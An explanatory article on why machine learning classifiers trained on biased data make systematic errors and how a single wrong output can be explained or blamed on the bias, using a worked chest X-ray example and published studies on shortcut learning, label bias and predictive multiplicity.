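# Explaining individual wrong outputs of machine learning models trained on biased data

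## What does it mean to explain one wrong output?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to read X-rays, banks use them to score loan applications, and many people use them to answer questions. Training data are biased when they differ systematically from the cases the model is later used on, whether in which cases they include, how those cases appear, or how they are labelled. A model trained on biased data tends to make systematic errors, meaning errors that recur across cases sharing some property.

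Researchers can often measure such errors across many cases. Explaining why a model got one particular patient or applicant wrong is much harder, partly because "why" can mean several things.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "diseased" or "healthy". To build one by supervised learning, developers collect training examples, each an input paired with its supposedly correct label. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. The weights and the input together determine the output.

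Training is a search for good weights, and Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe it plainly. A loss function measures how far an output lies from the label. The simplest one counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, though in practice developers use smoother measures. The best weights are those with the lowest average loss over the training examples, which Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, write as

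θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f_θ the network with weights θ, ℓ the loss and N the number of examples. The usual way to get there is gradient descent. The algorithm takes an example or a small batch, works out for every weight which direction of change would lower the loss, moves each weight a little in that direction, and repeats. Developers then try the network on examples they had held back, and if it does well on those they put it to use.

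The average loss doesn't show which examples a model gets wrong. If each error counts as 1 and each correct label as 0, a network that mislabels 300 of 10,000 images has an average loss of 0.03, whether the 300 are scattered odd cases or all come from one clinic. The formula also has no term for why a label is right. If an input feature is correlated with the label in the training data, relying on it lowers the loss, whether or not it is connected to the disease. A core feature bears on the correct answer both in the training data and outside it. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the model should predict.

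### Why the learned numbers do not read as reasons

Developers choose a network's shape and learning algorithm but, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not typically decide the values of its weights. So there is no designer to ask why a given weight has the value it does. The weights also have no names. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, contrasted them with the variables of an ordinary program, where a reader can tell from a name like "last_character_typed" what a number stands for. A network's developers can identify a number only by its position, as the activity of a particular unit in a particular layer.

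Some models are simple enough for people to read. The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes a scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It adds up points for age and earlier arrests and compares the total with a threshold. A 26-year-old woman with three earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, scores one point, which is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts no further arrest. Anyone can check the sum and see that it does not use her sex or race. People call large networks opaque because, although one could in principle work through their millions of multiplications by hand, doing so would not produce anything a person would recognise as a reason.

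Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing which real-world patterns the trained network encodes. Learning opacity means not knowing how training produced the network, and it remains even with full access to the code, the data and every intermediate weight. They cite a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, invisible to the eye, flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have foreseen by looking at the data. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible. That may be true of the full course of training, but to explain one error, it might be enough to know that some feature predicted the label in the training data and that the network came to rely on it.

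Since the weights themselves do not help, researchers mostly turn to post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training without changing the model. The chapter *Explainability* warns that several partial explanations of the same output can all be correct, and that none of them shows that the model was right. Explanations may also lack faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what actually produced the output. An explanation can be sensible and even describe the picture accurately, but still be unfaithful.

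### Three questions about the same error

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) discusses a photograph of a jay that an image classifier mistook for a little blue heron. For each candidate phrase, the paper's method finds a matching direction in the network's internal representation, shifts the photograph's representation slightly in that direction, and measures how much the score for "little blue heron" rises. The phrase "wetland habitat" raised the score the most. Two older methods, which choose phrases by similarity rather than by their effect on the score, produced generic descriptions such as "bird in motion".

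"Wetland habitat" is a decent answer to why the model gave this output, because the heron score moves with it. It leaves open why the model chose heron rather than jay, because the measure that picked the phrase tracks only the heron score, and a wetland might raise the jay score too. (When Yamauchi and colleagues grade their explanations, they do use a margin between classes, but it is the margin over the strongest rival, which need not be the jay.) To explain why the model learned to treat wetlands as a mark of herons, Yamauchi and colleagues needed different evidence, the training images. Most of those for the little blue heron show wetlands, which suggests that they produced the error. Establishing this would take something like counterfactual retraining, which means training again on altered data to see whether the output changes.

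Philosophers call a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" contrastive. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) adapts their work to AI and takes its standard from the philosopher Peter Lipton, for whom a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture of a crow. The crow's beak, feathers and wings all count towards "crow", but a magpie has those too, so a good answer to someone who asks why the label was not "magpie" cites the magpie's white colouring instead.

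Temple, whose objection Miller recounts, held that the contrast adds nothing, because "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a longer statement. Lipton replied that answering the longer question would require far too much. To explain why a barn burned down and did not stay standing, one would have to list everything that made it burn, including the oxygen, and then say why barns normally survive. Most people who ask about a barn fire want to hear about the dropped cigarette. For wrong outputs, Lipton's view seems more convincing, because the correct label provides the contrast case.

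*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) defines one kind of explanation as a smallest set of features sufficient for the prediction, and another as a smallest set that, if allowed to change, lets the prediction change. For example, suppose a bank's model approves loans only for people with a steady income and no missed payments, and an applicant fails both conditions. The lack of a steady income is sufficient for the refusal, but the model would still refuse an applicant who gained a steady income, because of the missed payments. Someone who took the reason for the refusal as advice on how to reverse it would therefore be misled.

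*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) found the same gap in a real image classifier. It measured which visual concepts raise the network's score for "beagle", and separately which ones raise the margin of "beagle" over "English foxhound", a breed the network often confuses with beagles. One concept from the beagle set lowered the margin, favoring the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but mattered much less to the choice between the two breeds, because hound-like features raise both scores and partly cancel. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the method's two top-ranked concepts shifted the margin more than removing two at random. But the beagle ranking averages over many photographs, so it describes the boundary between the breeds better than it describes any single mistake.

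Why the model learned to behave as it does is a different question again, because the answer lies in its training. *Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a model that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The model misclassified a sentence advising viewers that the best way to enjoy a film was to lower their expectations. Scoring the words of the sentence picks out "best", but doesn't explain why the model relies on that word. Scoring the training examples turns up reviews with real praise, such as "another best of the year selection", but doesn't show how they affected the output for this sentence. Both methods are needed to see that the model had not learned to separate two uses of "best".

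Training examples on their own can explain very little. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, a 2022 paper, describes a hypothetical model that wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore, with a training photograph of a tiger given as the explanation. The tiger may have been mislabeled, or both animals may have stood in similar grass, but the photograph alone does not show which of these caused the error.

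### Kinds of bias and kinds of explanation

Training data can be biased in several ways, and one dataset can be biased in more than one of them. Some groups may be missing or nearly so, as when a collection of X-rays contains hardly any children. The data may contain spurious features. Experimenters sometimes add one deliberately, called a planted bias, so that they know the true cause of the errors. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest, and the resulting network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture. Labels may be skewed, meaning that whoever or whatever assigned them erred more in one direction, or more for some people than for others. Or the label may be a proxy that measures the wrong thing, as when a tool meant to predict crime is trained on arrest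 records.

Explanation methods differ mainly in what they examine. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, for instance by covering patches of an image with grey squares and seeing how the prediction changes. Training data attribution scores training examples by how much they influenced a given output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these two families, along with methods that score a network's internal components, use much the same techniques on different objects. Other researchers look for error slices, which are groups of cases with a shared property on which the model errs unusually often. Concept methods match a property that people can name, such as "wetland background", to a direction in the model's internal activations.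 Researchers can also ask a language model to explain its own output, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) pairs such self-explanations with experiments that alter the input to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

### The X-ray example

Chest X-rays are useful for studying these questions because they often contain spurious features. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It scored 0.940 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so the network did better on patients doctors had already diagnosed.

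Real cases, however, are easy to misinterpret. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined attention heads, components of a network that set how much weight each patch of an image gets. One head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp their codes, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Painting over the stamp with realistic tissue texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by about half in those images and not at all in the others. These results don't show that hospital data taught the network to focus on the stamp, or that the network used the stamp to diagnose. The network had trained on general photographs, so the head favoured corner text before the network had seen any X-rays. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a classifier that had trained on X-rays, only 10 of 200 diagnoses changed, and changes were no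 more frequent among those 123 images than among the rest. They believe that other parts of the network carry the same signal. They may be right, but the result is equally consistent with the head mattering little to the diagnosis.

A hypothetical example with fixed numbers avoids some of this uncertainty. Suppose developers train a classifier on 10,000 chest X-rays, half from diseased patients and half from healthy ones. Some images have a hospital tag in the corner (the spurious feature), and some show a real sign of the disease in the lungs (the core feature).

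| Training images | Diseased (5,000) | Healthy (5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| With hospital tag | 4,750 | 250 |
| Without hospital tag | 250 | 4,750 |
| With disease sign | 4,500 | 500 |
| Without disease sign | 500 | 4,500 |

Within each column, diseased or healthy, the tag and the sign are independent, so a tagged image is as likely to show the sign as an untagged one. The tag matches the label slightly more often than the sign does.

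After training, the model classifies two new patients, A and B, as healthy from their X-rays. Both have the disease, but only A's X-ray shows the disease sign, and neither X-ray carries a tag. For each patient, one can ask why the model output "healthy", why it output "healthy" rather than "diseased", and why it learned to respond to such images in this way. Miller's account also allows contrasts between actual cases, such as why the model classified A as healthy but a tagged patient with the same sign as diseased. An explanation that is right for A may be wrong for B because B's X-ray lacks the sign.

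## How does biased training data produce systematic errors?

Training lowers the average loss, and in the X-ray example a network can lower it a lot by using the hospital tag alone. A rule that calls every tagged image diseased and every untagged image healthy gets 9,500 of the 10,000 training images right, or 95%. A rule based on the disease sign gets 9,000 right, or 90%, so its loss is higher.

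### What the best possible learner would do

A network can also use both features. The tag and the sign are independent within each label, so the number of training images with each combination is the label's total multiplied by the two shares. For example, 5% of the 5,000 diseased patients (250) have no tag, and 90% of those (225) show the sign.

| Training images | Diseased | Healthy | Share diseased |
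|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and sign | 4,275 | 25 | 99.4% |
| Tag, no sign | 475 | 225 | 68% |
| Sign, no tag (like patient A) | 225 | 475 | 32% |
| Neither (like patient B) | 25 | 4,275 | 0.6% |

The last column shows the probability of disease that a learner would output if it combined the two features perfectly. Bayes' rule gives the same figures by multiplying odds. Half the training patients are diseased, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A missing tag is 19 times as common among healthy patients as among diseased ones (95% against 5%), which divides the odds by 19. A visible sign is nine times as common among diseased patients, which multiplies the odds by 9. Patient A, who has a visible sign but no tag, has odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of disease. Patient B has neither, and the missing sign divides the odds by 9 instead, leaving 1 to 171. Both chances are below one half, so the model outputs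 "healthy" for both patients.

The tag moves the log-odds up or down by 2.94 and the sign moves them by 2.20, so the tag determines the prediction whenever the two conflict. The margin is fairly small. If the tag had matched the label in 89% of the training images instead of 95%, its odds factor would have been about 8, and the same learner would have classified patient A as diseased.

Taking account of the sign changes the model's confidence but none of its predicted labels. The model still makes the same 500 errors as one that uses only the tag. It misses all 250 diseased patients without a tag and wrongly diagnoses all 250 healthy patients with one. Its average error rate is 5%, but its error rate among untagged diseased patients is 100%, even though 225 of those 250 X-rays show the sign. More images from the same source would not help, because the model already makes the best use of the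 ones it has.

Suppose a hospital then installs the model, but tags there are unrelated to disease. If half the tagged patients and half the untagged patients are diseased, the model is right half the time.

| Rule | Accuracy on images like the training data | Accuracy where tags are unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the tag, or combine both features | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the sign | 90% | 90% |

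Developers who test the model on images they held back from the same collection would see only the first column and would choose the tag.

### Where the bias comes from

A poorly trained model may do worse for some patients than for others whatever data it had. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, set such failures aside and define dataset bias as the kind that even a perfect model would reproduce, one with no error at all on its training data. They write about medical images and about groups of patients who differ in some attribute A, such as race, sex or place of treatment. An image then has two parts: X_Z, the features that the disease itself causes, and X_A, the features that reveal the patient's group. Y is the label. The data are unbiased if

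p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A)

for all values of y, x_Z and x_A. In other words, for someone who already knows the disease features, the group features are of no further help in predicting the label. For photographs of skin lesions, as Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, X_Z might be the pixels of the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. Such a dataset is unbiased if using skin colour does not help a model classify the lesions. The X-ray example fails this test. Among all training images that show the sign, 90% come from diseased patients, but among those that show the sign and have no tag, only 32% do.

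Jones and Glocker trace bias of this kind to a causal path from the patient's group to how the disease looks, how common it is, or how people label it. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. In their medical example, doctors in some places refer patients for ultrasound earlier in the disease than doctors elsewhere, so the scans show the same condition at different stages depending on where the patient lives. In *No Fair Lunch*, an earlier account of the same taxonomy, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) write that a model trained on these scans will pick up traces of the local scanner, because the location helps in interpreting the image.

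A prevalence disparity means that the disease is more common in one group than in another. Jones and Glocker's case concerns race and unequal access to healthcare. In the earlier paper's more detailed account, a model learns to predict biopsy results from images of skin lesions, but patients enter the dataset only if they can get to a dermatology clinic. The share of diseased patients in each racial group therefore depends on who reached a clinic as well as on who was ill. The X-ray example is also a prevalence disparity if the tag marks a particular hospital, because 95% of that hospital's patients in the training data have the disease, compared with 5% of other patients.

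Annotation disparities arise when data from different groups are labeled by different standards. In the primer's example, a language model extracts disease labels from radiologists' reports better in some languages than in others. Two patients with the same condition and similar scans can then get different labels.

The appropriate remedy depends on the type of disparity. Resampling the data so that the disease is equally common in each group is a reasonable remedy for a prevalence disparity, but it does not correct wrong labels. For unfair presentation disparities, the 2023 paper found no general remedy except collecting better data.

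### A deployed case: costs in place of illness

Labels can be biased even when every record is accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly would therefore give a sick Black patient the same score as a healthier White patient.

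*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the article with its figures. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected for its programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Although Black patients cost more per year on average ($8,442 against $7,540), spending on them did not keep up with their need, because they also had many more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20).

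To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the difference in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In Jones and Glocker's terms, this looks like an annotation disparity, in which the label for the same illness depends on race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with the recorded costs would therefore have found nothing wrong. Finding the problem required a second measure of health, which Obermeyer and colleagues had because they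 could link the scores to patients' diagnoses and laboratory results.

### Who bears the errors

One might expect that if annotators mislabel the patients of one group, that group will suffer the errors. Whether it does depends on how easily the model can tell which patients belong to it. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this subgroup separability, and they start from the law of total probability:

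p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Here p(y | x, a) is the probability of label y for an image x from group a, and p(a | x) is the probability that an image like x comes from group a. If the image identifies the group, for example through a hospital tag, p(a | x) is close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for the rest, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, p(a | x) is the group's share of the data, and the model applies the same blend of the groups' rules to all patients.

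Suppose two groups are of equal size, and annotators wrongly mark a quarter of the diseased patients in one of them as healthy. Take an image for which the true chance of disease is 60%. In the mislabelled group, only three quarters of the diseased patients keep their correct label, so such an image has a 45% chance of being labelled "diseased". A model that can recognise the group will output 45% for a patient from it and call that patient healthy, while a similar patient from the other group gets 60% and a correct diagnosis. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will output 52.5% for both patients and call both diseased, because the correct labels from the other group raise its estimate above 50%.

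This protection has limits. If annotators mislabelled half the diseased patients in one group, the blended figure would be 45%, and the model would miss patients from both groups equally often. The many fairness tests that compare error rates between groups would show no difference.

Jones and colleagues tried this on eleven dataset-attribute combinations. They first measured separability by training classifiers to predict the attribute from the image and scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

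| Images | Separability of each attribute | Harm from mislabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs (PAPILA) | Sex 0.642, age 0.812 | None significant |
| Skin photographs (HAM10000) | Sex 0.723, age 0.803 | None significant |
| Skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin type 0.891 | None significant |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Age 0.920, race 0.936, sex 0.980 | Greater at higher separability |
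| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | Age 0.930, race 0.951, sex 0.986 | Greater at higher separability |

For each combination, they picked one group and relabelled a random 25% of its diseased patients as healthy. They trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all twenty on unaltered labels. Where separability was below 0.9, the altered labels did no statistically significant harm to either group. Above 0.9, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, and fell further as separability rose, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The exception was sex in the MIMIC X-rays, where accuracy also dropped significantly for men, whose labels were unaltered. Jones and colleagues believe the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with fewer examples for each.

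The table also shows a weakness of the experiment, which is that all the combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all those below are photographs of skin or retinas, so something else about X-rays might explain the result. In a further test, Jones and colleagues froze each trained disease classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. Classifiers trained on the altered labels contained more information about the group when the images offered more of it. Classifiers trained on the original labels showed no significant relation between the two. So the networks do seem to have picked up group membership when the biased labels made it useful.

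### Why networks learn easy features first

In the X-ray example, the tag predicts the label better than the sign, so even an ideal learner would rely on it. Real networks can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts better, because the spurious one is easier to learn.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for an artificial task. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called "exclusive or", or XOR. The third entry is the spurious feature, which matches the label except in a small share λ of cases, called the minority. The remaining entries are noise. A network that learned the XOR rule would make no errors, but the rule is harder to find than the spurious feature because neither of the first two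 entries predicts the label by itself.

LaBonte and Muthukumar train a small network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a random batch of examples. They assume that the minority share λ shrinks to zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. This happens after roughly as much training as would be enough to learn the XOR rule if the third entry were also noise.

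The proof also shows how this happens. The weights start out small and random, and those for both features grow at about the same proportional rate. Each step also adds a fixed amount, which is smaller for the XOR feature by a factor of about √d (about 100 with 10,000 entries), so the spurious feature soon dominates. By then the network classifies the majority cases confidently and correctly. Because their loss is almost zero, these cases hardly change the weights any more. The minority cases are too few to make up for this, so the XOR feature practically stops growing.

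The theorem's assumption about λ excludes a fixed minority share, such as the 5% of X-rays in which the tag and the label disagree. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough fixed share, the network eventually learned the XOR rule, mostly in different neurons from those that carried the spurious feature, but it never fully lost that feature.

A second result from 2026 gives a simple condition for which feature comes first. Fazla and Hashemi, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write α for the share of majority cases, and β_s and β_c for the strengths of the spurious and the core feature. If

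β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

then for some time at the start of training the network's average output is on the wrong side for every minority case. Its loss on those cases is above log 2, which is what a model would get by giving each label a 50% chance. With 95% of cases in the majority, the bracket equals 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. "Strength" remains an abstract quantity in this theorem, and the proof uses an approximation in which the network's internal features hardly change during training. It also covers only the beginning, so it does not rule out that the network recovers later. But the pattern does appear in practice. When Fazla and Hashemi trained an image classifier on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, its response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

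Researchers do not fully agree on the role SGD plays in this. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, conclude that its randomness helps networks avoid shortcuts. They treat each training example as a player whose strategy is to push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and strategies that lower the loss spread. In their model, every example ends up supporting the shortcut when gradient descent uses the whole training set at once, but the core feature when it uses small random batches.

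One experiment trained a network to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9) in coloured images. About 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both fitted the training images perfectly, and accuracy on new images was 97.10% and 98.06% respectively. This difference is weak evidence, because the new images had the same link between colour and digit, so a network could still do well by using colour. The gradients are more informative. After full-batch training they still separated the images clearly by colour, while after small-batch training they separated them by digit.

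The two theories contradict each other less than it seems. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains a separate part for each feature and ask which part training will strengthen. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the part for the core feature never starts to develop. Their theorem also uses very large batches, which keep the randomness small, and a minority that disappears in the limit. In the coloured-digit data, by contrast, a tenth of the digits had the "wrong" colour. Small batches may well help when there are enough minority cases to learn from and do little when there are almost none, but neither paper proves this.

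The learning rate also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on spurious features, and its experiments suggest that confident errors on minority cases play an important part in this effect. Two teams that train on the same biased X-rays with different learning rates could therefore get models that fail on different patients.

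### A few examples can be enough

In all these cases the spurious feature is present throughout the training data, but extremely rare features can also affect a model's predictions. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a layer of random noise, to a few training images from one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set amount (10 percentage points for datasets with ten classes). For the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough to produce a marked effect. Small squares in a corner generally had less effect than noise spread over the whole image.

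The same thing happened with natural photographs, though less reliably. Yang and colleagues removed every training picture that had a certain setting, such as autumn or water, and put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, a network trained with ten such pictures among tens of thousands began to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind of object.

The link seems less strange given that the pattern appeared only in the chosen class, so no training example contradicted it. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier face-recognition experiment whose training data contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The resulting classifier rated anyone against a pink background as more likely to be Tony Blair.

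Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed in these experiments, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. Changing the network's architecture or the optimisation method did not remove it. Penalising large weights and adding noise to the training images reduced it but never eliminated it. The bias that explains a single error may therefore lie in a handful of images that no summary of the dataset would show.

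### No fair lunch

Everything said so far about the X-ray example depends on knowing that the tag is spurious, which was given as part of the example. Someone who had only the 10,000 images and their labels could not work this out.

The same table of training images could have arisen in two ways. In the first, researchers collected most of the diseased patients from a hospital that stamps a tag on its X-rays and most of the healthy ones from hospitals that do not. The tag will then be no evidence of disease or health once the model is in use, so patient A, who shows the sign, should have odds of 9 to 1 in favour of disease. In the second, the tag comes from a specialist ward to which doctors send, and will keep sending, nearly everyone they suspect of having the disease. A missing tag is then real evidence of health, so 32% is the right estimate for patient A and the error was bad luck.

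The 2023 paper "No Fair Lunch" defines a fair model as one that does best on data without any unfair causal paths. But for any training set, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit the data equally well, and a model that is right under one will be wrong under another. Jones and Glocker call this problem, first described in that paper, "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no model can perform perfectly in every possible setting. Every method for measuring or removing bias therefore relies on assumptions about how the data came about, and on an ethical judgement about which differences between groups a model should use.

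Jones and colleagues pair each unfair case with a fair one that has the same structure. Age predicts Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, much as race predicts biopsy results in the skin lesion data, but age is a real risk factor, and a model that didn't use it would make worse predictions. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs, which is a presentation disparity like the one in the ultrasound data. As a rough test, they suggest imagining the model being used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the link would still exist. If not, the link is probably unfair.

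The same point explains why hiding group membership from a model often fails to improve it. In their 2024 paper, Jones and colleagues prove that when the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing group information lowers the model's performance if it changes what the model encodes. In the X-ray example, a model without access to the tag scores 90% on images like the training data, while a model with access scores 95%. The model without access does better only on images where the tag is no longer linked to disease.

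The competing causal accounts are rarely equally believable, but judging between them takes knowledge that is not in the training data. Hardly anyone would suppose that a stamp in the corner of an X-ray causes lung disease, because people already know about stamps and lungs. Kusner and Loftus give a less obvious case in a 2020 essay. Suppose a dataset records people's country of origin, religion and type of work, and whether they obtained a visa. Without further assumptions, data from a process in which religion affects the decision can look exactly like data from one in which it does not. Kusner and Loftus recommend using experiments and expert knowledge. For example, a researcher who suspects that health professionals treat ethnic groups differently could show them two patient profiles that differ only in the name.

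Jones and colleagues accept that the problem may be manageable in fields where datasets have a common structure and the sources of bias are clear. They doubt this applies to medical imaging, because scanners, patients and clinical routines vary so much. In the X-ray example, however, whoever assembled the images could settle the question by explaining where the tagged ones came from.

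## Can one particular error be blamed on the biased data?

If the people who assembled the X-rays confirm that the tag only marks which hospital took the picture, the training data were biased. A patient with a wrong result can then ask whether the bias caused it. By the obvious counterfactual test, an error is due to the bias if a model trained the same way on data without the bias would have got that case right.

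Suppose the developers collect 10,000 new images, with the tag on half the diseased and half the healthy ones, so that it no longer changes the odds. The disease sign is as common in each group as before. Patient A shows the sign, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of disease, so the retrained model classifies A correctly. Patient B doesn't show it, which gives odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance, so the model still outputs "healthy". By this test, the bias caused A's error but not B's.

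Retraining corrects 225 of the biased model's 250 errors on untagged diseased patients in the original collection. The sign is visible in those 225 cases but not in the other 25. Someone who knew only that the model misclassifies every patient in this group would probably blame the bias for any one of these errors, and would be wrong one time in ten.

The bias also produces correct outputs. The biased model correctly diagnoses 475 diseased patients who have a tag but no sign, because of the tag. The retrained model misses them, and it wrongly diagnoses the disease in 475 healthy patients who have the sign but no tag. On the original images, it corrects 450 errors and makes 950 new ones. Comparing overall accuracy before and after retraining therefore gives no information about A.

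Whether the bias is to blame can also depend on what counts as the output. Retraining raises B's estimated chance of disease from 0.6% to 10%, which doesn't change the output if the model labels patients "diseased" only above 50%. But if a hospital orders a second reading for everyone above 5%, B would get one only after retraining, so the bias is to blame for the error in B's case. Patient A would get one even with the biased model, which estimates A's chance at 32%, so there is no error in A's case.

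### Other causes of the same error

B's error has a different cause. B's X-ray lacks the sign, so no model that has only the tag and the sign can tell B from a healthy patient. Statisticians call this irreducible noise, but it is irreducible only for the given inputs, and adding a blood test might remove it.

A model can also make errors because it is too simple for its task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained a smaller and a larger version of the same network, with 5.3 and 19.5 million adjustable numbers. On one type of eye scan, average accuracy was 86.7% for the smaller version and 91.1% for the larger, so the smaller one was making errors that a better model could avoid. On chest X-rays the two did about equally well (83.0% and 82.8%). Errors can also come from too few training examples or from chance in the training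 process.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate such causes for gaps in error rates between groups. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from one source and training a model on each. For any case, the main prediction is the one that most of these models give, and the optimal prediction is the best one possible from the available inputs. Noise (N) is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction. Bias (B) is the error of the main prediction measured against the optimal one. Variance (V) is how often single models depart from the main prediction. For groups 0 and 1, the expected gap in error rates is

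|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where each letter stands for a group average. (With two labels, a model that departs from a wrong main prediction is right, so variance counts as negative for such cases.) "Bias" here is the statistical term. It means that the learning method tends to miss the best answer, for example because it fits straight lines to a curved pattern, and it can be large even when the data represent everyone perfectly.

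Differences in variance call for more examples, differences in statistical bias for a more flexible model, and differences in noise for new kinds of information about each person. Chen and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Their model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimate that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data from the same source. Too little data therefore caused much of the gap between the groups, but a particular woman can't tell from this whether more data would have corrected her own result.

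Chen and colleagues leave biased labels and the origin of the data out of their analysis, an omission that matters a lot for patient A. If all the imagined training sets come from the biased collection, the optimal prediction for A is "healthy", and A's error counts as noise. An analyst who considered only that collection would therefore attribute the error to chance. If the standard is instead a population in which the tag is uninformative, the optimal prediction is "diseased". Models trained on the biased data mostly predict "healthy", so the same error counts as statistical bias.

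### Chance in training

Training twice on the same data can give two different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) defines predictive multiplicity as the case where models of nearly equal accuracy "assign conflicting predictions to the same individual".

Lockfisch and colleagues measured how often chance in training changes individual predictions in medical imaging. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The models' accuracies almost never differed by a statistically significant amount. Yet the share of test images on which at least two models disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound, which had only 546 training images. These figures probably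 understate the role of chance, because everything else in training stayed fixed.

All the models gave the same wrong answer for some chest X-rays. Lockfisch and colleagues read this as a sign of systematic bias that the models share. The agreement rules out the random starting weights as the cause, but not the other possible causes. Patient B would also get the same wrong answer every time, and a correctly classified patient whose recorded label was wrong would be counted as an error every time.

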